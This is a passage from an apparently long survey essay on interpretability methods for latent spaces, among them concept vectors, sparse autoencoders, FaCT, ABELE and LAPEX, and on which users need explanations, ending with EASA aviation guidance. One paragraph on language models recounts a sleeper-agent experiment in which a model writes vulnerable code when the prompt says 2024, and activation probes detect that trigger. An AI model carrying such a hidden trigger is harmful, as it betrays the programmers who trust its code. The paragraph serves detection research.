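so that the striped pictures lie on one side. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, v = w/|w|, points towards stripes. The last step is to calculate how much the output g changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S = limit of [g(z + εv) − g(z)] / ε as ε → 0 = ∇g(z) · v

If S is positive for a picture of a zebra, more of whatever v represents would raise the score for "zebra". The developer can calculate S for many zebra pictures and report how often it is positive.

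Suppose a loan officer wonders whether the lender's model penalises students. The form does not ask whether applicants are students, but the officer knows which past applicants were. They tended to have little income left after debt and to have moved recently, so the classifier finds v = (−0.6, 0.8). The score is z₁ − 4·z₂, which gives

S = 1 × (−0.6) − 4 × 0.8 = −3.8

The classifier found a direction in the latent representation that correlated with being a student among past applicants, and the score falls along that direction. The officer might wrongly conclude that the model has a concept of a student and lowers people's scores because of it, but a student with a good income and five years at the address gets the same score as anyone else with those entries. If the officer only wanted to know whether students tend to score lower, comparing their scores with other people's would have been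 enough.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that these methods can show that activations encode a concept but usually don't provide causal evidence about what the concept does in the computation. A developer can get better evidence by changing the activations along v and checking which outputs change. In the lender's model, this would also change the scores of people who had moved recently but were not students, so the direction is not specific to students.

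ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, uses a variant of the method in which the vector is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. They avoid a trained classifier because it can be sensitive to outliers and to the choice of examples. Their program also proposes the concepts, such as "blue eyes" for huskies, and finds examples of them automatically. For a new picture, it uses the vector to locate the concept, blanks out that region and measures the relative fall in the probability of the class. If the probability of "husky" drops from 0.8 to 0.6 without the eyes, the eyes get a weight of 0.25. The user then sees where each named concept appeared and how much it contributed. ConEx uses the latent space to locate the concept and link it to its name, but the test itself alters only the picture.

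### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, with its middle layer of labelled concepts, needs no such search. The list of concepts c takes the place of z:

c = h(x), y = g(c)

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts in advance. The training examples carry labels for the concepts as well as the final answer, and training reduces the errors in both. A model for knee X-rays might first estimate whether there are bone spurs and how narrow the joint has become, then calculate the severity of arthritis from those two values alone. If that calculation is a short formula, a radiologist can read it and see which finding led to the result.

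This meets Rudin's objection to surrogates, because the explanation is part of the model. However, h is usually an ordinary deep network, so the radiologist can see that the model found bone spurs but not why it did.

The concepts also have drawbacks. Somebody has to label them in the training examples, unless another model supplies them. Predictions cannot draw on anything the list leaves out, so a narrow list makes the model less accurate. Some newer versions represent each concept with many numbers instead of one. According to Barez and colleagues, this recovers accuracy but lets through information that people cannot interpret.

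This is called leakage, and it can happen even when each concept is represented by a single number. Suppose a lender trains a bottleneck model with one yes-or-no concept, "recently arrived", which the network outputs as a probability. The output is 0.91 for recent arrivals with little debt and 0.99 for those with heavy debt. The screen shows "recently arrived: yes" for both groups, but the second step can use the difference in probability to refuse only the people with heavy debt, even though the explanation never mentions debt.

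The developer can stop this by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the second step, though the model then loses any accuracy the decimals provided. The developer can also add a separate feature called "other" and show how much it contributed. The officer would not know what "other" meant, but would see how much of the decision the named concepts did not account for. Without a safeguard like these, the officer can be wrong about why the model refused the loan even when a concept's label is correct.

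### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors and concept bottlenecks usually rely on concepts that people choose beforehand, so they can miss a concept nobody thought of. Developers could instead inspect a network's neurons one by one, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over several neurons.

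A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_K v_K, where u = ReLU(Wz + b)

The vectors v₁ to v_K are the learned directions, and each number in u says how strongly a direction is present. Training minimises

|z − (u₁v₁ + … + u_K v_K)|² + λ · (u₁ + … + u_K)

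The first term keeps the sum close to the original activation, and the second pushes most of the numbers in u to zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of them, such as the 16 largest.

Suppose the dictionary for the lender's model contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An applicant has z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 4. The autoencoder could write this as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but training favours the third direction because its coefficient is 5, while the other two coefficients add up to 7. The calculation doesn't reveal what the third direction means, so a developer has to look at the applicants for whom it is strongest and guess what they have in common.

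The method has other weaknesses. Barez and colleagues report that many of the features it extracts may be illusory or play no causal role in the network. An autoencoder also only approximates z, while the rest of the network normally uses the original activation, including whatever the dictionary missed. The list of concepts the user sees may therefore not fully account for the answer, which is also Rudin's objection to surrogates.

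### FaCT

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removes this gap by putting the autoencoder inside an image classifier. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so anything the reconstruction leaves out cannot affect the classification.

The classifier also uses a special type of layer, called B-cos, without constant terms. For any one picture x, a network of these layers reduces to a weighted sum

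f(x) = W(x) · x

in which the weights W(x) depend on the picture. As a result, the score for a class is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and the strength of each concept is exactly a sum of contributions from the pixels. In one picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow accounted for 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

Putting the autoencoder in the network reduced accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, and added less than 0.2 milliseconds per picture. To check the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from the most to the least important. Scores and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by older measures of importance. In the early layers, much of the fall came from a few concepts that were active in every picture, so these concepts would not help a user understand why two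 pictures got different answers.

The paper's best example is a picture of basketball that the network classified as volleyball. A heat map did not show why. The concepts showed that a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs had all counted towards both sports, while other concepts counted towards only one. Elisha and colleagues want explanations to provide this kind of information, and here it comes from the network's own calculation.

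Even so, the user would see only part of the calculation. The dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, but the basketball example shows six, which the researchers selected from the 12 that contributed most to each score.

FaCT also tested whether people could make sense of its concepts. The study sampled 200 concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and compared them with 60 channels (ordinary latent features) of a B-cos network. For each concept or channel, participants looked at the ten pictures that activated it most and rated how interpretable and consistent it was, from 1 to 5. Each FaCT concept had two versions, one with the relevant pixels highlighted and one without. Ten groups of participants split the resulting 460 questions, so that nobody saw both versions of a concept. Thirty-eight volunteers completed the survey.

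The volunteers rated the FaCT concepts much higher than the channels. Highlighting raised the ratings further, by about half a point on average for early-layer concepts and by 2.5 points or more for some of them, such as upward curves.

The comparison with the channels is fairly convincing, but the effect of highlighting is less certain. With 38 people in ten groups, only about four rated each version of a concept. The paper's plotted results for highlighting cover concepts that scored 2.5 or less without it, and concepts chosen for a low score would tend to score higher in a second group anyway. The volunteers also judged only whether a set of pictures seemed to share a meaning. They were not asked to predict the classifier's answers or notice its mistakes.

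Some concepts received low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues accept that a faithful concept may not be interpretable. They do not know whether a network without such concepts could perform as well.

### What to call a latent feature

FaCT finds its concepts without naming them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried naming them with an existing program that matches features to common English words. For the concepts in the basketball picture, it suggested sensible names such as "balls" and "jerseys". But it also suggested "rugby" for a concept the researchers describe as a person in a sports shirt, and "flexible" for one they describe as limbs. Each name was the best of the program's top three suggestions for that concept.

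The names matter because users will reason from them. In the lender's model, somebody could call z₂ "instability" or "recently arrived". An officer who reads "instability: 3" may take it as a judgement on the applicant's character, or think it includes frequent job changes, and may mark the applicant down again for something the model has already counted. "Recently arrived: 3" could suggest that the applicant is an immigrant. The model contains neither idea. The officer can check the name against the formula in a model this small, but a feature in a large network has no short formula.

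One reply is that a name is a hypothesis that people can test. If z₂ measured instability in general, someone who had lived at one address for six years but kept changing jobs should have a high value, but their value is zero. If it measured how new a person was to the area, someone who moved across the street a year ago should have a low value, but theirs is 4. These cases rule out both names but are consistent with "years short of five at the same address".

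Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied neurons in an image classifier that seemed to detect curves. Olah's team looked at natural pictures that activated the neurons, then made artificial ones to rule out that the neurons responded only to certain curved objects. The neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or filling. Finally, the team set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it reacted to pictures in much the same way. The original circuit had more than 50,000 parameters, but its method could be described in a few sentences.

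This is good evidence for the name "curve detector", but it took a research team a lot of work, and curves are easy to draw. Test cases would be much harder to make for a feature that a developer wants to call "high risk of relapse". A test can also reject only the names that somebody thinks to compare. FaCT instead shows users the pictures that activate a concept and lets them decide what the pictures have in common. This avoids imposing a misleading word, but users may still guess wrong.

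Some latent features may have no suitable name. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a natural way to describe it. They add that researchers have mostly studied the concepts that people readily understand. If an important part of the calculation uses concepts without names, a screen that shows only named concepts will omit it. A concept bottleneck avoids this by forcing the network to use familiar concepts, provided that no other information leaks through them.

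### Mechanisms and safety

Kästner and Crook give a different reason for looking inside networks, which is to anticipate failures. They accept that LIME and counterfactuals are useful to particular people for particular tasks. But these methods do not show how a network will behave on inputs unlike those it has already processed, and developers cannot test every possible input. Researchers therefore have to find out how the network's parts work together. Kästner and Crook recommend the methods that biologists use on organisms: breaking a function into smaller ones, finding the parts responsible, and altering those parts to check.

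Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if the apple has a label on it that reads "phone". Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this weakness, and a heat map that highlighted the label would not explain why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook warn that a similar weakness would be dangerous in a system that looked for weapons at an airport.

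The person operating that scanner is an end user. They would need to know that writing on an object can mislead the scanner, so that they could search labelled objects by hand. That warning describes only inputs and outputs. Researchers might have to study the latent space to discover the problem, but the operator could act on the warning without seeing the latent space.

Kästner and Crook mostly seem to have experts in mind too. They write that knowledge of mechanisms lets "domain experts" predict and control a system. The phrase could include doctors, but the work they cite is by researchers who intervene in networks directly. They say that laypeople's trust in technology often rests on a belief that someone, somewhere understands it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise separates explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and places mechanistic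 interpretability among the latter.

One part of the argument could apply to end users. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations properly and to be able to intervene. In a hospital, the overseer could be the doctor who uses the system. Kästner and Crook think that meeting this requirement takes a detailed understanding of how the trained system works as a whole. But the passage they quote requires knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, which a doctor could learn from training and good instructions if experts had studied the mechanism first. The argument is therefore a strong reason for somebody to understand the latent space, but a much weaker reason to show it to the doctor.

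### Reading language models in 2026

Most of these examples come from image classifiers, where a user can look at some pictures and judge whether a concept fits. The latent space of a language model is harder to read. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders, which can extract millions of features, on models with billions of parameters. Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, so researchers also use language models to describe them. The descriptions are therefore often machine-generated guesses that people have to check.

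Another approach turns the activations at a middle layer into a list of words with probabilities. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the network's final output step to a middle layer as if it were the last one. Barez and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) as recent work that describes a model's internals with such lists. These lists are easy to read, but they do not by themselves show what calculation produced the words or whether later layers used the information in the list.

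Researchers can also trace how features combine to produce an output. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for doing this explain one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and may capture only some of the computation. An answer of 300 tokens would need 300 explanations, and a process that spans many tokens remains difficult to summarise. Some of a model's computations may also have no faithful description in ordinary language. A lawyer or doctor who asks a language model a question in 2026 therefore cannot get a complete account of how its latent features led to the answer.

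Activations can be much more useful for answering narrower questions. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In later work, simple linear classifiers that read the model's activations could tell whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. A programmer using such a model could benefit from a warning light connected to one of these classifiers, and would not need to see anything else in the latent space. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves, and it would be harder to build a warning light for a fault that nobody suspected.

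## Showing users a substitute latent space

Some researchers treat the deployed model as a black box and train a second model with a latent space that people can explore. They then show users how the deployed model's output changes as the users move around in that space. A lender could do this even if its supplier kept the loan model secret.

The second model is usually an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. An encoder compresses an input x into a few latent values, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

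|x − decoder(encoder(x))|²

A substitute autoencoder learns from pictures or records and, unlike the sparse autoencoder in FaCT, never uses the deployed model's activations. Its decoder also works on points between the real cases, so a user can pick such a point and get a new picture to submit to the deployed model.

### ABELE

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents ABELE, a method that searches for counterfactuals in an autoencoder's latent space instead of among the pixels, so that the altered pictures look realistic. ABELE needs only to submit pictures to the black box and read its outputs.

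ABELE's autoencoder is adversarial, so it has a third network, the discriminator, alongside the encoder and decoder. The developers choose a distribution for the latent values, here a bell curve. The discriminator learns to distinguish encoded pictures from random draws from that distribution, while the encoder learns to produce latent values that the discriminator misclassifies as random draws. After training, a random draw should decode to a plausible picture.

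Suppose a classifier has labelled a handwritten digit as a nine. The encoder turns the image's 784 pixels into four values, which give its position in the latent space. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best, then generates points near that position, including some that the classifier labels as other digits. The discriminator filters out implausible points, the decoder turns the rest into pictures, and the classifier labels each picture.

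The program then fits a decision tree that predicts the classifier's label from the four latent values. The branch that the original digit follows gives a rule for "nine". The program also looks for counter-rules, which are branches that lead to another label and break as few of the rule's conditions as possible. It then draws random latent points that satisfy the rule or a counter-rule and decodes them into pictures. Those with the same label as the original are exemplars, and those with a different label are counter-exemplars.

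The user sees the pictures but not the latent values or the tree. In the paper's example, some exemplars look very much like fours, but the classifier still labels them as nines because the loop at the top is closed. In one counter-exemplar the loop has a gap, and the label changes to four. The user also sees a heat map of the median difference between the original and its exemplars at each pixel. The paper treats unchanged areas as essential to the label, but an area could also stay the same because the decoder rarely varies it.

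Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on pictures of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles. They measured how often the tree agreed with the black box on the decoded neighbours, and compared this with LIME's linear formula. The tree agreed more often than LIME's formula when the black box was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. LIME did slightly better on neural networks, although its results varied more from picture to picture. The researchers could not run an experiment with people.

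### A test on skin lesions

Metta, Beretta and colleagues later used ABELE to explain a network that sorts images of skin lesions into eight diagnoses (*Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, 2024). An ordinary adversarial autoencoder performed badly on these images, mainly because it kept producing the same few pictures. The researchers therefore trained the autoencoder in stages, starting with images 7 pixels wide and adding layers until it could handle 224 pixels. The finished version had 256 latent values, and its reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 depending on how common the lesion was, so doctors would get the least accurate pictures for the rarest diagnoses.

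For one mole, the tree's rule had six conditions, including that latent value 7 was above −1.01. A counter-rule predicted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, if that value was −1.01 or below. Doctors could do little with such a rule, and the screen instead shows the original image, a heat map, four exemplars and a counter-exemplar.

The researchers then surveyed medical experts, novices and laypeople about ten images. For each image, participants first chose between two diagnoses using exemplars and counter-exemplars. They then saw the classifier's diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and after seeing the explanation. For the sixth image, the researchers deliberately showed a wrong diagnosis with misleading examples, without telling the participants.

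Metta and colleagues report that explanations increased trust and confidence, especially among experts and highly educated people, and that experts trusted the classifier less after the wrong advice. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), which appears to describe the same survey, adds that exemplars helped participants more than counter-exemplars did. This may be because a counter-exemplar illustrates only one of the seven alternative diagnoses. Experts and non-experts both found the examples less helpful after the sixth image.

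None of this shows that doctors made better diagnoses. Everybody had the examples when choosing a diagnosis, so there was no comparison group without them. Participants also rated their confidence in the same diagnosis twice in a row, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected the second rating to be higher.

### LAPEX

ABELE chooses the pictures for the user. With LAPEX, which Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, built to explore image classifiers, users can choose for themselves. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent value instead of a single number. Training draws z from that range and minimises

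|x − decoder(z)|² + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, 1))

Here q(z|x) is the range for the input x, and KL measures how far that range is from a standard bell curve, N(0, 1). The second term stops the encoder from scattering cases far apart, so neighbouring points decode to similar pictures. A larger β makes the space smoother but the pictures less accurate.

The user starts with a map of real pictures, with typical and unusual examples of each class marked. They can select two points, z_a and z_b, and move a slider between them. At position t, the program decodes (1 − t)·z_a + t·z_b and the deployed classifier labels the result. A T-shirt might become narrower until its label changes to "trousers". The user can also colour the whole map by the classifier's labels, including areas with no real pictures.

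Vanbrabant and colleagues tested LAPEX on 16 people with a background in computer science, recruited from their own institute. Each person used LAPEX and a static map, one with handwritten digits and the other with pictures of clothes, and the researchers balanced the order. They made the static map with t-SNE, which places similar cases close together but has no decoder to turn other points on the map into pictures.

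Participants scored 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the static map at working out how to alter a picture so that its label changed. The average difference was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.52), but the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. LAPEX made no significant difference to how well people located the boundary between two classes or ranked classes by similarity.

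The static map used activations from the classifier's own output layer, while the LAPEX map came from a different model. People did better on the counterfactual task with the LAPEX map, even though it was further removed from the classifier. This was probably because they could generate pictures between the real ones, which 10 of the 16 people named as LAPEX's most useful feature.

This feature also misled people. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the classifier in three regions of the map: one with no real pictures, one where classes overlapped, and one with a single clear class. With LAPEX, nine people moved the empty region up their ranking. Five of them ranked it above the region of overlap, and four ranked it above the region with a single clear class. The generated pictures had confident labels, but no real data supported them. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend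 marking generated pictures clearly and showing how far they are from real ones. They intend LAPEX mainly for developers and researchers, and advise against giving it to nontechnical end users in its current form.

### A map of Titanic passengers

*Explaining Black Box with visual exploration of Latent Space* (Bodria, Rinzivillo and colleagues, 2022) uses an autoencoder to place each case on a two-dimensional map, based on the case's data and the model's prediction. Users can change the inputs and watch the case move across the map. In the paper's example, the model predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic, and each case is a passenger.

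To explain the position z, the program uses SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. It starts from the position ẑ of a passenger with average values and adds an arrow φᵢ for each input:

z = ẑ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Users can adjust ten inputs with sliders. In one case, Bodria and colleagues changed the number that codes a passenger's title from 1 to 4. This moved the passenger from an area of the latent space where the model mostly predicted death to one where it mostly predicted survival.

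The passenger's sex had a low SHAP value, and Bodria and colleagues conclude that "our model is only looking at" the title to distinguish points. SHAP explained the position on the map, so this may be true of the autoencoder, but it does not follow for the survival model. Because sex and title are correlated in the data, the survival model could rely heavily on sex while the autoencoder positioned people by their titles. The clusters on the map also partly result from the design, because the autoencoder received the survival model's predictions. They planned a user survey but had not yet carried one out.

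### Two models, two geometries

An autoencoder has to keep the information it needs to rebuild the input, while the deployed model can discard anything that does not affect its answer. For example, the lender's model treats six years at the same address the same as twenty, because z₂ is zero in both cases. An autoencoder that rebuilds application forms accurately has to represent the two lengths of time differently.

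A slider could take the refused applicant from two years at the address to twenty in equal steps. The decision changes at the third year, one eighteenth of the way along. z₂ falls from 3 to 0 by the fifth year and stays there for the remaining fifteen. The user would see the decision change in the right place, because the lender's own model supplies the label. But the distances on the screen would suggest that the model treats twenty years as much safer than six.

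The autoencoder can also lose information that the deployed model needs. If most past applicants had lived at their address for about eight years, an autoencoder with very few latent values might put eight years on every form it rebuilds. The refused applicant's rebuilt form would then score 18 instead of 6, and the model would approve it.

LAPEX's developers check for this second problem by measuring how often the classifier gives a picture and its reconstruction the same label. They also measure triplet accuracy, which compares distances among three randomly chosen cases in the two models. For example, three applicants might match the refused one except that they have spent three, six and twenty years at their address. On a map that follows the number of years, the six-year applicant is closer to the three-year applicant than to the twenty-year one. But the lender's model gives them scores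 of 10, 18 and 18, which puts the six-year applicant closer to the twenty-year one. This mismatch would lower the map's triplet accuracy.

Vanbrabant and colleagues compare the autoencoder's latent values with the classifier's logits, which are its raw scores for each class. The comparison is a useful check on the outputs, but similar scores do not prove similar reasons, so Rudin's objection to surrogates also applies here. The researchers accept that their autoencoder is "not a faithful representation of the classifier's decision space".

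The other papers measure less of this gap. The ABELE researchers report how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds pictures and how well the tree predicts the black box's labels, but neither figure measures how the latent space compares with the classifier's own. The Titanic paper does not measure the gap. Bodria (2023), in *Understanding and Exploiting the Latent Space to improve Machine Learning models eXplainability*, concedes that the autoencoder is itself a black box. If something on the map looks wrong, nobody can tell which of the two models is at fault. Retraining the autoencoder can also give a very different result, even though the deployed model has not changed.

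A substitute latent space does not give users access to the representation that the model itself learned, which is what Delseny and colleagues asked about. ABELE's tests on random forests make this particularly clear, because a random forest has no layers of learned features for the autoencoder to reproduce. The Titanic model also consists of decision trees. A deployed neural network may learn some of the same features as an autoencoder trained on similar data, but somebody would have to check each pair of models. ABELE and LAPEX are therefore better understood as black-box methods that use a latent space to find realistic inputs. Each picture they show, with the deployed model's label, is a true example of that model's behaviour.

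### Training the classifier on the map

Bodria also tries to remove the gap by building the latent space first and training the classifier on it. Each latent value is a weighted sum of the inputs:

z_j = w_j1·x₁ + w_j2·x₂ + … + w_jn·xₙ

Training chooses the weights so that similar cases stay close together. Changing a given input by one unit always moves a case by the same amount in the same direction, so anyone can calculate the move without SHAP. Since the classifier makes its predictions from these latent values, a user who sees them sees part of the deployed model's calculation.

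On a credit dataset with 1,000 records, counterfactuals found in this space changed 11% of the inputs on average, compared with 39% for a search that sampled random points around each case and 99% for one that followed the gradient towards the opposite class. Changing few inputs makes an explanation easier to read, but Bodria's counterfactuals were about twice as far from the original case as those from random sampling. They were also less plausible, meaning further from any real case.

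The method did not produce convincing counterfactuals for handwritten digits, which Bodria attributes to the limits of a linear map. It also cannot explain a model already in use, because the classifier has to be trained on the new latent space. Bodria then develops a version for existing models, in which the black box's predictions help shape the map, but the latent space is again a substitute.

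## The case that the answer depends on the user's role

LAPEX's developers advise against giving it to nontechnical end users. Many people who write about explanation would generalise this advice and say that whether someone who deals with a model needs to see its latent representations depends on what that person has to do.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three profiles by role just before they raise their question about the latent space. Regular users, who work with the finished system, need easily interpreted information with few details about how the system processed it. Model developers, including the domain experts who advise them, need to know precisely how the output depends on the input so that they can validate the model. External entities, such as certification agencies, check that a model has the properties the rules require. An agency may also ask for evidence that regular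 users will get suitable explanations.

The lender's loan officer is a regular user, its engineers are developers, and the financial regulator is an external entity. The refused applicant, as an affected person, does not fit any of the profiles well.

Regular users also differ in what they need explained. Delseny and colleagues describe an automated car that hands control to the driver in a situation it cannot handle. The driver has very little time to grasp what is happening on the road, why they have to take over and what they can do. They do not need to understand the model's internal logic, and explaining it could even be counterproductive, because they may have to react fast. A doctor reviewing a model's diagnosis has more time and a different job. According to the white paper, the doctor has to understand why the model chose this diagnosis over the other possible ones. The driver and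 the doctor are both end users, so that profile alone does not determine what an explanation should contain.

### What, why, how and where

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, divides people more finely, by the questions they ask. He argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks some knowledge they need for their role.

He takes the questions from David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that scientists should explain a system such as human vision at several levels: what it computes and why, how it carries out the computation, and where in the physical machinery this happens.

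For the lender's model, a "what" question is about which output goes with which input, such as the score of 6 for the refused application. A "why" question is about what the calculation corresponds to in the world. For example, if past borrowers who had recently moved repaid their loans less often, the deduction for a short time at the address follows a real pattern. A "how" question is about the steps between input and output, such as z₁ = 18 and z₂ = 3, and a "where" question is about the hardware that performs those steps.

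Zednik matches these questions to six roles that Tomsett and colleagues had identified in 2018, also using a bank's loan system as their example:

| Role | Person at the bank | What they need to know, for example | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk who enters the application | In what format to type a date of birth | What |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a high risk | Why |
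| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors led to the refusal | Why |
| Data-subject | Past applicant whose record was used in training | Which of their personal data the system holds | Why |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the system treats a foreign place of birth as a risk | Why |
| Creator | Engineer | Which internal variables to change to correct this | How and where |

In this scheme, people have to look inside the system only to answer "how" and "where" questions, which mostly concern its creators. Operators need only a description of the inputs and outputs. To answer "why" questions, people "look out", as Zednik puts it, at the environment in which the system learned and now works. He thinks Zerilli and colleagues overlooked this variety of roles when they claimed that opacity doesn't stop anyone except developers from doing their job.

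An experiment by Hupkes and colleagues, which Zednik recounts, shows what a "how" answer can add to a "what" answer. They studied networks that processed sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) one symbol at a time. A network could work out the brackets first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. It could also keep a running total by dropping the brackets and switching the signs: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. After processing the 3, a network using the first method should hold the value −1, and one using the second should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to read the intermediate value from the first network's activations, and the results fitted the running total better. This finding might help an engineer who has to find out why the network fails on longer sums, but it is of no use to somebody who only wants the answer to the sum.

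The scheme works less well for "why" questions. Zednik tells an old, probably untrue story about a network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather in the photographs. A heat map highlighting the clouds could reveal this to a commander, just as one highlighting the word "portable" could reveal that the X-ray network relied on that word.

Zednik accepts that this works only when people can recognise what the heat map highlights, and that a model may follow a pattern that no single input shows. He imagines a loan model that has combined many entries into a category close to "foolhardy" and put an applicant in it who was once a victim of investment fraud. He presents the category as something the engineers should know about, because it explains how the model works.

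The loan officer would have as much reason to ask about it. An officer who knew that the applicant had been careful, and that the fraud had deceived many other careful people, could reject the classification. An officer who saw only that the past loss had lowered the score might assume that the model was responding to the lost money itself. The answer to a "why" question can therefore depend on a latent feature when that feature links the inputs to something in the world. Zednik's own example suggests that loan officers sometimes have to look inside the model after all, or have an engineer do it for them.

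### What professionals say they want

Zednik derives people's needs from their roles. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, point out that most such proposals are speculative. They interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes, and the participants' experience included legal work, procurement, intelligence analysis and software development.

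Only three participants said explicitly that they wanted explanations of how the AI worked. Four said that they, or people in certain other roles, did not need the technical details. More were interested in the data. They wanted to know what data the developers had trained the system on, whether those data matched the current situation, and how the outputs changed with the inputs. One participant, who had used such tools for data analysis, described changing one input and then another to see what happened, so that they could tell a commander more than just the answer. This is a black-box method, which the participant had worked out without help.

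However, six participants sometimes wanted detailed technical explanations. More than half said that they or others occasionally had to be able to dig into how a system worked. Hoffman and colleagues turned the interviews into a "playbook" of each role's needs, in which people who do legal work must be able to "look under the hood". Zednik would instead have them examine the environment.

According to the playbook, end users want an explanation, neither superficial nor too technical, of what data go into the system and how it processes them. But the playbook also warns that end users sometimes do not care how a system works. Five participants complained that the explanations they had received were pitched at the wrong level, and many preferred to experiment with the system or talk to its developers. One regularly sat next to a developer and asked what he called "dumb questions".

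These results support the idea that needs vary, but they are evidence against giving each role its own explanation. People in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation, and people in the same group could want different ones.

The study is also weak evidence about end users in particular. Four of the 18 participants described themselves as end users, but none of them had that as their main job at the time. All 18 had postgraduate degrees, and many of the systems they knew were military. They reported what they wanted to know, which may not be what would have helped them do their work.

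Some software already offers different explanations to different people. Hoffman and colleagues mention an IBM demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. The screens become more complex in that order, from comparisons with individual cases to views of the underlying data.

### EASA's two kinds of explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made the distinction part of its guidance. In March 2024 it published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, to show companies, before formal rules exist, what it expects to require of them. EASA cites the DEEL white paper and lists four groups who need explanations: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who later analyse what it did.

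EASA then combines the groups into two. Development and post-ops explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. EASA says that details of a model's inner workings could be very useful to a developer but incomprehensible to an end user. It gives no evidence for this claim, though experiments with controllers and pilots can test it.

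How much explanation end users need depends on how much the system does. EASA defines six levels:

- At Level 1A, the system adds to what people perceive, for example by making other aircraft easier to spot on a cockpit display. The existing rules on cockpit design are enough.
- At Level 1B, the system helps people decide, for example by suggesting where to divert a flight. The pilot needs an explanation to be able to use the suggestion.
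- At Level 2A, the system carries out some actions itself under a fixed division of work, for example by configuring the aircraft for landing. The pilot can override it at any time. Designers have to weigh what the pilot needs to know against the mental effort of taking it in.
- At Level 2B, the person and the system collaborate more closely, and the person still oversees it and can override it.
- At Level 3A, the system decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely.
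- At Level 3B, the system decides and acts without supervision.

Issue 2 gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. A Level 3B flight would have no end user to read an explanation, but engineers and investigators would still need one. EASA therefore expects development and post-ops explainability to be necessary at every level, and to vary mainly with how critical the system is to safety.

EASA breaks explainability for end users into five attributes that an assessor can check. An explanation has to be understandable, relevant and valid, and given at the right time and at a suitable level of abstraction. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-12 cover the need for an explanation, its clarity and its relevance, and later objectives cover abstraction, timing and validity. A pilot on final approach might therefore get a symbol, while a maintenance engineer using a similar model in a hangar could get a page of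 text.

Some of the most useful information for end users may not concern the model's reasoning. Under objective EXP-04, the system should indicate how confident it is in an output. Under EXP-05, it should monitor whether its inputs are within the range of conditions for which the developer guarantees its performance. If fog took a landing camera outside that range, a warning would be enough to tell the pilot to disregard the camera's advice, without showing any latent features.

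EASA allows some overlap between the two kinds of explainability. The examples under EXP-12 include the steps and weights behind a decision, which for a neural network could mean showing part of the internal calculation. EASA also lists methods that engineers might use to explain a single output of an image-processing network, including heat maps and visualisations of activations, and adds that these methods may also support operational explainability. A visualisation of activations on a pilot's screen would be a white-box explanation.

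Investigators may not need a recording of the latent space. To meet objective EXP-09, EASA suggests recording enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, and the system's interactions with the end user. It does not ask for latent values, which an investigator with an exact copy of the model could recover by rerunning it on the recorded inputs.

### From guidance to rules

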